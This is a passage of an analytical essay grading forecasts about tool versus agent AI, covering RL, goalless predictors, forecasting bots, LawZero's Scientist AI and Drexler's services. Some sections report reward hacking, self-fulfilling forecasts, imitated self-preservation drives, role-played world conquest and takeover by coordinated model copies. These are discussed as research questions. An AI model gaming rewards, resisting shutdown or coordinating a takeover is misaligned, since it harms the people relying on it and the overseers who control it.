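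Exploring can also take too much computation. Gwern accepted that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, though he expected them to end up ahead. When a model attempts a long task and the only reward is a pass or a fail at the end, the whole attempt yields at most one bit of information. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, where he estimates that reinforcement learning on long tasks gets less than one bit per million tokens the model generates. In prediction training, the model learns from every token, and a token it had given a 1% chance carries 6.6 bits.

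If the model fails every time, the reward carries no information. Gwern's example is a robot arm that moves at random and almost never grips anything, so it has no success to learn from. He called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". An agent therefore needs some other way to start succeeding occasionally.

### The same model with and without tools

The simplest test of claim 7 is to give one model the same questions twice, once with programs it can run and once without. Humanity's Last Exam is suitable because, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, its 2,500 questions, written by experts in dozens of subjects, have clear answers that a quick internet search does not supply.

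A page of notes also called *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* gives the scores the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for one of its own models.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Net reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 30% |

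With 2,500 questions, both gains are too large to be due to chance. DeepSeek's model with tools also scored higher than Mythos Preview without them, so being able to act made up for a large difference between the models. But each company ran its own tests, and DeepSeek did not describe its tools, so its larger gain is harder to interpret.

Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, and write and run code. It could use up to three million tokens, and its history was compressed every 50,000. Because it could have found the exam's answers online, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read every transcript. If a transcript showed that an answer came from such a site, Anthropic marked it wrong. Some leaked answers may have gone undetected, but they are unlikely to explain most of a gain of nearly 200 questions.

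Part of the gain may come from thinking for longer, since a model that reads pages and runs programs also uses more computing on each question. Gwern would count this as support for his view, because his list of choices includes how long to keep computing. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving even when they use more computing on a task than they did in training. But a model can think for hours and still leave every outside action to a person, so thinking longer also helps tool AIs.

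These scores show that a model does better with information and calculations it has requested, as claim 7 predicts. They don't show that the model has to fetch them without a person, because they don't measure how well it would do if someone ran the searches and pasted the results into a chat window. In practice, few people would run dozens of searches for one exam question.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a predictor

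Reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts, is the equivalent of acting in training. Gwern's example was AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself and became superhuman, partly by exploring positions that never appeared in those games.

For language models, the best evidence came from a policy dispute. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reported how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text before any reinforcement learning. He proposed that AI companies use this measure, the pretraining loss, to help set shared limits on their progress. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).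 He published Anthropic's losses too, but pointed out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning.

Kaplan set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
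|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so the losses are comparable only within each company.

OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, and the largest gains were on problems with checkable answers. The predictor hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the index score rose by 22 points. Epoch AI found that the best models were gaining 16.6 points a year on its own version of the index. If the scales are similar, 22 points is about 16 months of progress.

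With GPT-4.5, OpenAI took the opposite approach and scaled up prediction training, roughly tenfold by Ord's account. The model was clearly better at prediction, and it scored ten points above GPT-4o but 12 below o3. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 is the closest thing to a direct test of Gwern's prediction that the best tool would probably be less intelligent than the best agent.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had some too, and o3 spends longer thinking before it answers. Kaplan also had a reason to pick these models, since he was arguing against limits based on loss alone. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with "much of the gain" from GPT-4o to o3, which seems about right.

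An analysis of models that anyone can download avoids some of these problems because nobody picked the pairs. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured how well each one's original predictor did on recent text. He then fitted a straight-line formula:

`capability score = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date)`

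Log-perplexity is another name for the loss. The last term, c, is how much the score rises each year among models whose predictors are equally good. It was estimated at 6.9 points, while the best downloadable models were gaining 13.3 points a year overall. So about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%) came from sources other than better prediction. These include reinforcement learning, but also better example answers and any other improvement developers made after the first stage. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to the leading companies' private models.

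Prediction has started to matter more again. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Pachocki's data that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. But pretraining has been improving since GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. Capability scores did not speed up to match (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026), and researchers do not agree on why.

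### New ability or better use of the old?

Higher scores after reinforcement learning could mean that a model has learned something new, or that it now reliably does what it could already do occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, from April 2025, is the best-known attempt to find out. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and gave them many tries at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is:

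`pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k`

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 tries. The models that had been through reinforcement learning did better than the original predictors when given one try, but worse when given many.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a predictor solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second, because training strengthened a habit that works only on the first. With one try per problem, the average score rises from 10% to 45%. With 100 tries, the predictor solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

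The same study found that the predictor could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. It concluded that the predictor set the limit on what reinforcement learning could achieve. Training a model to copy a stronger model's reasoning did add new reasoning patterns.

That conclusion is still in dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that presents problems in a planned order. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* takes a middle position. For tasks a model can already solve with enough computing, letting it think longer is often more efficient than training it more. But reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that the model could not solve before, however long it thought.

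For long tasks, there is little practical difference between making a model more reliable and giving it new abilities. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right and cannot recover from a mistake would finish a 1,000-step task about once in 19 sextillion tries. If training raised its reliability to 99.9% per step, it would succeed more than a third of the time. Every correct step was already within the original model's reach, but nobody could have run that model enough times to expect it to finish the task.

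Even if the 2025 study is right, it limits claim 7 more than it refutes the claim, because trying many times helps only if something can recognise the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones. Someone who asks a medical question, for example, gets one answer and has no answer key to check it against.

### The intelligence forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, made the best objection to Gwern in 2023. He accepted that agents would be useful and that people would not always stay in the loop. But he argued that intelligence comes from computing power, and that the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict fixed data. He called the resulting model an "intelligence forklift" and considered everything that turns it into a chatbot or an agent a small addition.

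Part of Barak's argument was that developers could never make the enormous number of small corrections needed to train a large model if the model had to act and wait for a reward before each one. He estimated that the predictor accounted for 99.9% of the computing behind GPT-3.5.

That share is out of date. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pretraining. By January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that increasing this spending was producing major gains and that the leading companies were intent on increasing it. The most extreme published case is Cursor's programming model Composer 1.5. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor says it used more computing for the model's reinforcement learning than for its pretraining. Digital Applied treats this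 as typical of the leading companies, but one specialised programming model is weak evidence for that.

The share of computing used for reinforcement learning may be the wrong test of how much it adds to a model's ability. At first, reinforcement learning produced a large share of the improvement with a small share of the computing. If long tasks yield less than a bit of information per million tokens, a company could now devote half its computing to reinforcement learning and get much less than half of the model's ability from it. Barak assumed that intelligence rises with the computing that goes into a model, but OpenAI's models don't fit that assumption well. GPT-4.5 took far more pretraining than GPT-4o, yet o3 beat GPT-4.5.

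Barak's claim that reinforcement learning depends on prediction, and not the reverse, is better supported. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, which for language models comes from training on prediction, while a predictor can be useful without reinforcement learning. Three years later, Pachocki took a similar view, writing that the many methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. He had reason to stress prediction because he was arguing for loss as a measure of progress, but his company also trains and sells some of the leading agents.

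Barak and Gwern's views were closer than they sounded. Gwern wrote that an agent benefits from being a better tool, and that reinforcement learning is the "least bad" way to learn to control something complex. They disagreed mainly about how much the second stage of training adds, and the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for that stage to be a minor addition.

### Has learned search taken over model design?

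Gwern expected the same process to extend to designing the models themselves. He imagined a service where customers would upload some data and say how serious each kind of mistake would be. A network running on a large cluster would then search for the best design, using what it had learned from thousands of earlier jobs. He also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who guessed in January 2019 that automated search would replace all the recent training tricks in less than ten years.

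AI now does part of this work, though in a different way. The language models that beat experts in TasteVal worked like researchers and were not networks trained to search through designs. They invented nothing new in the solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, so they were mostly combining and adjusting methods people had already found. But according to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

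This forecast is unresolved. Chollet's deadline is the start of 2029, and TasteVal's eight problems cannot show who or what designed the leading models of 2026.

### Grading claim 7

**The claim held for use.** When they could run searches and programs, both models answered more questions on an exam that its creators had designed to resist searching. A stricter grader could choose "partly held", because Gwern wrote "any Tool AI" and because a person could in principle run the same searches.

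**The prediction partly held for training.** Models that learned from their own attempts scored far higher than similar models that had learned less this way, and o3 beat a model that was better at prediction. But Gwern also said that agents could get better results with "less computation, less data, less manual design". Reinforcement learning has become a large expense and extracts very little information from each long attempt. It still requires manual work too. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, and a flaw in the reward of a single one can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task.

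A grader could fairly upgrade this to "held", since Gwern attached conditions about data and computing and cared most about which system ends up more intelligent. A grader who accepts the 2025 study's conclusion might instead downgrade it, on the grounds that acting made models more dependable but not more intelligent. That would be reasonable for short problems with checkable answers, but harder to defend for tasks with hundreds of steps.

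## Did powerful predictors stay free of goals?

Reinforcement learning made language models more capable, but it also rewards them for what their outputs achieve, and that could give a system goals. Claim 8 is Karnofsky's view that a very capable predictor can do without any. People who discuss it often run together three statements that need separate grades:

- A strong predictor can exist without goals.
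- Developers will leave it without goals.
- The most capable AI systems will be predictors of this kind.

Claim 8 is only that such a predictor can exist, though Karnofsky's emails show that he expected all three statements to be true. If a company builds a predictor without goals and then trains it to run errands, that is evidence for claim 8 and against the other statements.

### The method Karnofsky expected

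In Karnofsky and Tallinn, Karnofsky compared prediction to arithmetic. He wrote that computers far surpassed people at arithmetic almost as soon as someone had worked out how to program them, and that they did it by following a procedure people already understood. He thought prediction would go the same way, with a computer applying a pure form of the human method to more data and with fewer distractions. He doubted that trial and error would work without a perfect simulation of the world, because no laboratory could repeat the millions of years of real-world trial and error in evolution.

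Developers succeeded without finding the brain's method. They train models by a kind of trial and error, but on text people have already written rather than in a simulated world. That text was a good enough substitute, at least for learning to predict. Tallinn came close to this possibility on 12 May 2011, when he asked whether Karnofsky meant a method without "unsupervised learning". Unsupervised learning is learning from data that nobody has labelled, as language models do.

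Other parts of Karnofsky's sketch fit much better. His program used a fixed set of data too large for any human to process, like the text that developers collect. Its prediction function only did calculations. He argued that a computer comparing several actions, like a person doing the same, has to estimate what each action would cause without taking it.

Tallinn doubted that such a calculation would be harmless. On 17 May he wrote that an oracle might have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true. He suggested that anyone designing an oracle consider what it would do if asked whether P equals NP, a famous unsolved problem about what kinds of puzzles computers can solve quickly. If the oracle prefers a future in which it has the answer, and knows more physics than we do, something has to stop it from taking whatever it needs to find out. Karnofsky replied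 that people from the Singularity Institute had often made this argument to him, but that it had only made sense to him for a program designed to rewrite its own code or collect its own data.

That exception is close to the dangerous case, in which a company trains a forecaster on outcomes that its published forecasts can affect. Suppose a bank has an even chance of failing. A forecast of 50% that leaves those odds unchanged has an average loss of 0.69. A forecast of 99% might start a panic that makes failure 99% likely, and the average loss would then be only 0.06. Because training lowers the model's loss, it would favour the forecast that causes the panic. Ordinary prediction training doesn't create this incentive, because it uses fixed records of banks that have already failed or survived.

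Prediction therefore doesn't require Tallinn's implicit goal. Pressure toward that goal appears when the results of a system's own outputs feed back into its training.

### Proteins and weather

The clearest examples of predictors without goals come from science. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, takes the sequence of building blocks in a protein and predicts the position of each atom, with a confidence score for each part. Its developers trained it on structures that laboratories had measured. A 2024 version also handles DNA and small molecules, but it still only predicts shapes.

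GraphCast, a 2023 weather model from the same company, learned from about four decades of weather records. It receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. A program feeds each prediction back in to get the next one, and 40 rounds make a ten-day forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model since February 2025, alongside its older physics-based model.

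These sciences now have agents too, but the agents are separate software from the predictive models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists "foundation models" and "AI agents" under different headings for both biology and earth science. An agent that plans experiments can call AlphaFold, as Codex calls a search program, without changing AlphaFold itself. Kohli's *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) describes AI as science's newest instrument. One might expect that description from a Google DeepMind researcher, but it fits these models well.

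Protein design is also the closest working example of the program Karnofsky described in 2011. A program proposes many sequences, uses AlphaFold to predict the shape of each, scores the shapes with a formula the researchers wrote, and reports the best sequences. People then decide which proteins to make.

In both fields, developers didn't turn the predictors into agents, and plain predictors are among the best systems. But these are easy cases. A weather model can't change the weather, so nobody gains much by making it an agent. The training data also contain no goals to learn, since air and amino acids don't have any.

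### Models that can play any character

Text is different because people with goals wrote it. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, a pseudonymous researcher called Janus argued that models trained only on text were simulators, which did not fit the existing categories of agent, oracle, genie and tool. *Janus' Simulators*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains the idea for people who only know chatbots.

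A text model can be compared to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a stone rolling downhill and a fox chasing a rabbit, and the fox's goal is not a goal of the laws. By repeatedly applying a single rule for predicting the next token, the model can continue a railway timetable or a speech by an ambitious general. The general has aims within the text, but the model will write the general's defeat as readily as the victory if the story seems to be heading that way.

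This account explains some behaviour that is odd for an oracle. Alexander retells a story from Janus in which a user asked a model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a very clever AI would answer it and got a good one. The first time, the model had continued a text in which someone asks a question, and such texts often contain bad answers. An oracle with the one implicit goal Tallinn named would have tried to be right both times, so these models lacked that goal.

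Janus thought the model did not have the goal of predicting text well. A model with that goal would have reason to steer conversations toward text that is easy to predict, and to resist being switched off. But during this stage of training the model never acts on its own output, so nothing rewards it for steering. This is a sound argument about what training encourages, but it cannot rule out a goal that formed by accident.

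The goals came from the training data instead, a source neither Karnofsky nor Tallinn had discussed. Gwern had listed the worry that a very intelligent tool might discover dangerous aims while working out how to plan, and then carry them out. GPT-3 made this worry real for him. He pointed out that learning to imitate is a form of reinforcement learning on recorded behaviour. In 2023, Drexler reviewed his own 2019 report and found that language models showed intelligence emerging without goals. He added that they could readily role-play an AI with goals, including one with plans for world conquest, and so in effect become one.

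If a wrapper carries out every command that a simulated character types, a command to delete files will delete them whether or not anything behind the character wanted that. A goalless predictor is safe in the way Karnofsky meant only while a person reads its output before anything happens.

**Claim 8 held for the predictors that exist.** AlphaFold and GraphCast have no goals in any useful sense, and the best explanation of GPT-3's behaviour doesn't require goals either. A verdict of "partly held" would also be fair for language models, since a short prompt is enough to produce goal-directed behaviour. Karnofsky was writing about a predictor far more intelligent than people, and for that case the claim is undecided.

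### Why developers did not leave them alone

Few customers want a model that might answer a question with another question. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the results of its own outputs. If people rate flattering answers higher, the model learns to flatter.

In Alexander's description, training that punishes the model for playing bad characters and rewards it for playing good ones eventually leaves it playing a single character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. This is more stable than GPT-3's changing cast of characters. The simulators account leaves open whether the assistant is a role that the predictor now plays nearly all the time or whether training built preferences into the network itself. The behaviour of the agents now on sale is better evidence on that question than any argument about how they began.

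In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues attribute "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified, to both stages of training. They find it plausible that learning to imitate people leads a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and they think rewarding it for evaluators' approval makes the problem worse. Tallinn used a similar phrase in 2011, but he was concerned with the goal of answering correctly, while they are concerned with goals that come from human writing and approval.

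The prediction that developers would leave strong predictors as they are partly held. It failed for language models but held for proteins and weather, so it failed if only general-purpose systems count. In Karnofsky's defense, many developers of downloadable models publish the original predictor as well as the finished chatbot, so people can still use the predictor. But the companies with the most capable models sell the finished version.

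### Forecasting world events

Forecasting is a good place to check whether a plain predictor can beat an agent, because the product is itself a prediction. The customer wants the probability that a government will fall or a price will rise, and doesn't need the AI to act on it.

AI improved at forecasting very quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which a team of the best AI bots competes with a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

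| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is too small to show that either team was better. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The professionals look better as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot. The bot team's score also depends on which bots are included, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

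In another Metaculus contest, the Summer 2026 Cup, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August. De Neufville (2026) reported this in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a year after writing that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with a company that makes such bots, but the leaderboard is public.

The most disputed result is that AI models have likely matched "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. The benchmark's creators announced this in July 2026 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. According to Epoch AI, some of the questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. Nobody knows the answers when the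 forecasters submit their predictions, so a model can't have memorised them.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the newest models were being compared with two-year-old results. It had also complained in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that people were claiming parity based on a leaderboard with only database questions, which suit AI best. On market questions in April, superforecasters scored 80.3 and the nearest AI scored 75.8. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but it is right about the old baseline. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

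On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price and can copy it. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably did better. Matching a superforecaster on these questions may therefore take less skill than it seems.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the leading forecasters are usually specialised systems from start-ups, with wrappers made for forecasting. His earlier essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes these as leading language models with research steps, tools and other AI agents that work on parts of the question, so they aren't plain predictors. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind. That lead shows that the specialised systems add something, but not how much of it comes from searching.

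The best AI forecasters look for their own evidence, as an agent does, then give the user a number, as a tool does. Karnofsky could claim partial support from this, since the user still makes the decision and a bot that reads the news changes almost nothing in the world. But developers started from models trained by reinforcement learning and gave them a goal, so even in forecasting, the most capable systems of 2026 were not the predictors without motivations that he described.

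### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a design called Scientist AI. In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", which are the things a system is able to do. It aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

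LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes how the design is meant to work:

1. Developers label the training text so that "someone claimed X" is separate from "X is true".
2. They train a network to estimate how likely statements are to be true, by looking for the explanations that best account for the text.
3. They never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer.
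4. Ordinary code that people can inspect handles any searching or other action, and a safety check holds back answers that seem too risky.

The labels matter because of how the network is supposed to weigh explanations. It should approximate Bayes' rule:

`P(explanation | text) is proportional to P(text | explanation) × P(explanation)`

Suppose a website is full of praise for a new drug. An imitator would write more praise, while Scientist AI should infer why the praise is there. Say the drug has a 30% chance of working before the praise is considered. Assume also that a drug that works would attract this much praise 90% of the time, and that a useless one would attract it 60% of the time because its maker pays for reviews. The praise then raises the chance that the drug works to only 39% (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42)).

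The rule against rewarding consequences, which Bengio and colleagues call "consequence invariance", deals with the bank panic. They contrast their approach with older work on oracles, which was about containing a superintelligence once it existed, whereas they want to train one that never develops preferences. Karnofsky had drawn nearly the same contrast in 2012. In the Bengio design, as in Karnofsky's program, a predictor does the difficult thinking and readable code does everything else.

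On 2 July 2026, LawZero published a formal argument that the predictor could cause serious harm only by being dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, which its training does not encourage. As a much simplified example, suppose a dangerous plan gets through only if the predictor understates the risk in 20 separate answers. If each answer has an independent one-in-ten chance of understating the risk, all 20 will do so about once in 10^20 attempts. But if a single hidden cause makes the predictor understate the risk in every answer, the chance of disaster is the chance of that cause, which could be one in a hundred. The argument therefore depends on whether training can produce such a cause. LawZero acknowledges that its case rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

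The condition may be hard to follow once there is a product, because it also forbids using the results of deployment to choose the next version of the predictor. Software companies normally choose versions that way, keeping whichever one led to better outcomes for customers. A team could follow the condition throughout training and still break it when choosing the next version.

LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing to train core components. In September the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars, partly for an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing centre in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be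 Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The first use will be as a guardrail that blocks an action by another company's agent if it estimates that the risk of harm is too high.

A guardrail of this kind would make predictors a safety component for agents rather than the most capable systems. Bengio now wants to go further. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that his approach rests on a predictor without agency, trained without reinforcement learning. According to the host, Wiblin, he also believes he can turn that predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees. The July argument does not cover such agents, or people who deliberately misuse the predictor. Critics doubt that the method would be as sound in practice as in theory, and they expect it to arrive too late because the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

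The claim that the most capable systems would be predictors without goals did not hold up by 2026. The leading general-purpose models were all trained with reinforcement learning, and the top forecasting bots build on similar models. LawZero has not yet shown a system that could reverse this conclusion. A demonstration in 2027 would count as evidence if it compared LawZero's Scientist AI with ordinary models on the same tasks, and if success required more than catching other systems' mistakes.

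## Did capable AI arrive as separate services or as one agent?

Most of the claims so far treat advanced AI as a single system that is either a tool or an agent. Drexler questioned that assumption in 2019 and described advanced AI as a large collection of services. Claim 9, that it *can* take this form, is almost impossible to prove wrong. But Drexler's report also makes more specific claims, which a grader can test one at a time:

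- Specialised systems will do specialised tasks.
- General agents will offer "no compelling value".
- AI will automate AI research without any system rewriting itself.
- Learning will stay separate from use.
- People can "readily" prevent AI systems from colluding.

### What counts as a service

In a 2019 summary of Drexler's report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained that a service does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. A superhuman translator would be a service, even though it would need to know a lot about science, history and engineering. An agent trained on tasks with a fixed end would also be a service.

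One of the services would develop new services. If no system existed for a task, this service would train one or combine several existing ones. The whole collection could then do everything, even though no single system could, and Drexler considered that a form of general intelligence. He also thought this arrangement would be safer, because a system that has to finish one small job has little reason to make long-term plans.

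This definition is broad enough to include agents such as Codex, which delivers a service when it fixes a bug and stops. Ngo complained in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that Drexler had replaced a fuzzy idea of AGI with a fuzzy idea of a service. If every product that stops after finishing a task counts as a service, almost no evidence could contradict Drexler. A fairer test is whether developers divided the work among different systems, as he expected.

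### What Ngo expected instead

Ngo agreed with part of the forecast. He thought AI services might replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. A model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers, for instance, without understanding the law as a person does. But he made three forecasts that went against Drexler's model:

- People use mostly the same mental abilities for all their tasks. If AI services also need similar abilities, combining them in one system will be more efficient.
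- Many complex tasks do not split cleanly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he could not see how separate services for understanding and for writing would share it.
- Companies will push people out of the loop. Once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategy, there is no reason to keep the chief executive.

Shah thought services would come first because they need less computing, but he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. He expected this because, in image recognition and language, one network trained on a whole task had usually beaten a system that people had divided into parts.

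### One general model, many jobs

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. It had little to say about foundation models, which developers train once on a huge range of data and then adapt to many tasks. In 2023 Matthew Barnett used some invented numbers to show why this mattered. Suppose a company that starts from nothing must spend $1 trillion to automate any one task, such as translating or driving. Suppose also that a general model would cost $999 billion, and adapting it to each task another $1 billion. In billions of dollars, the cost of automating n tasks is:

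`separate systems = 1,000 × n`

`one adapted model = 999 + n`

The two approaches cost the same for one task. For 100 tasks, separate systems cost $100 trillion and the adapted model about $1.1 trillion. This is Ngo's argument about shared abilities, expressed in dollars.

Drexler reviewed his own report the same year and conceded that he had been wrong to picture a specialised system behind each service. Language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought the report's overall picture fitted well, because developers specialised the models for particular jobs with further training and instructions.

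Since then, general models have spread further. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that about 44% of the traffic from businesses that build on Claude involved coding, and that people in Hawaii used Claude unusually often for tourism. Separate companies might once have built one model for coding and another for tourism. Most of the smaller developers in the AI Agent Index built their products on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

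Specialised systems are still used for data unlike text. No chatbot has replaced AlphaFold for proteins or GraphCast for weather. Barnett also expected some specialisation because large general models are expensive to run. A company that only needs translations can save money with a smaller model, but one that wants an AI chief executive would probably pay for as much general ability as it could get.

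Drexler's claim that specialised systems would do specialised tasks partly held. It was right about proteins and weather but mostly wrong about language work, where a general model often follows specialised instructions. A reader who thinks Drexler was mainly writing about general intelligence could fairly judge that the claim failed. Ngo's forecast that shared abilities would favour one system held for language work. However, he thought developers would probably build such a system by training agents in simulated worlds, and most of the shared ability came from training models to predict text.

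### Did general agents have compelling value?

Drexler's argument against general agents resembled the economic argument for specialised workers. He reasoned that customers want particular tasks done, so a company would gain little by putting every ability into one machine. He also thought a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services.

In his review, Drexler accepted that because language models combined many abilities in one system, they had weakened the second argument considerably, though not decisively. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that someone would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable than an equally capable group of agents with narrower tasks.

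By 2026, customers were paying for agents that could each edit a program, research a market and fill in a form. They didn't need to find a different system for each job, and the agent could use what it learned in one part of a job to do the next. The claim that such agents would offer no compelling value was therefore wrong.

Drexler could object that the agent he meant has broad goals of its own and can reason about anything, while Codex works on a request and then stops. The prediction is undecided under that definition, because nobody sells such an agent. But his reasons were largely about the value of combining abilities, and customers have shown that they value the combination.

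### What does "unified" mean?

Barnett also credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed, because he thought GPT-4 was already more unified than a reader of the 2019 report would have expected. He also argued that the number of copies didn't settle the question, since Yudkowsky had always assumed that a dangerous AI would copy itself.

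Kokotajlo considered the copies of GPT-4 unified because they had nearly the same values and the same memories, and no factions competing for power. Drexler had described a world of separate parts that companies could combine like ordinary software. Kokotajlo wrote that there were instead three big laboratories with three big models.

Barnett used "unified" differently, to mean working together toward shared goals, as the neurons in a brain do. The copies of GPT-4 weren't making plans with one another, and each did a limited job for a user. He added that human assistants also have general abilities, yet an economy full of them still divides its work into separate jobs. If a later GPT model took over the world, he expected a coalition of millions of copies to do it.

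Their disagreement makes a large difference to the grade:

| Meaning of "unified" | Evidence by December 2026 | Whose view it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights (the numbers inside the network) | Many products run on the same few models | Kokotajlo |
| Same values | Copies share their training, but instructions can change how they behave | Mostly Kokotajlo |
| Same memories | Copies share what they learned in training, but each session has its own history | Both, in part |
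| Coordinated action | Copies can work as a team, but most sessions have nothing to do with each other | Mostly Barnett |

Shared weights and values matter most to someone worried that one flaw could affect thousands of products, while coordinated action matters more to someone worried about a takeover. Neither depends on how many companies there are. One participant in the 2023 discussion recalled Drexler saying that his whole collection of services could fit on one floor of DeepMind's building.

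Kokotajlo said he would have changed his mind if there had been millions of different versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, because that world would have looked somewhat like Drexler's. By 2026 companies had given the leading models millions of different instructions, but a few developers still made the underlying models. Kokotajlo was closer to the truth about how developers would build AI, and Barnett was closer about how it would behave, at least in ordinary use.

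### One agent or several?

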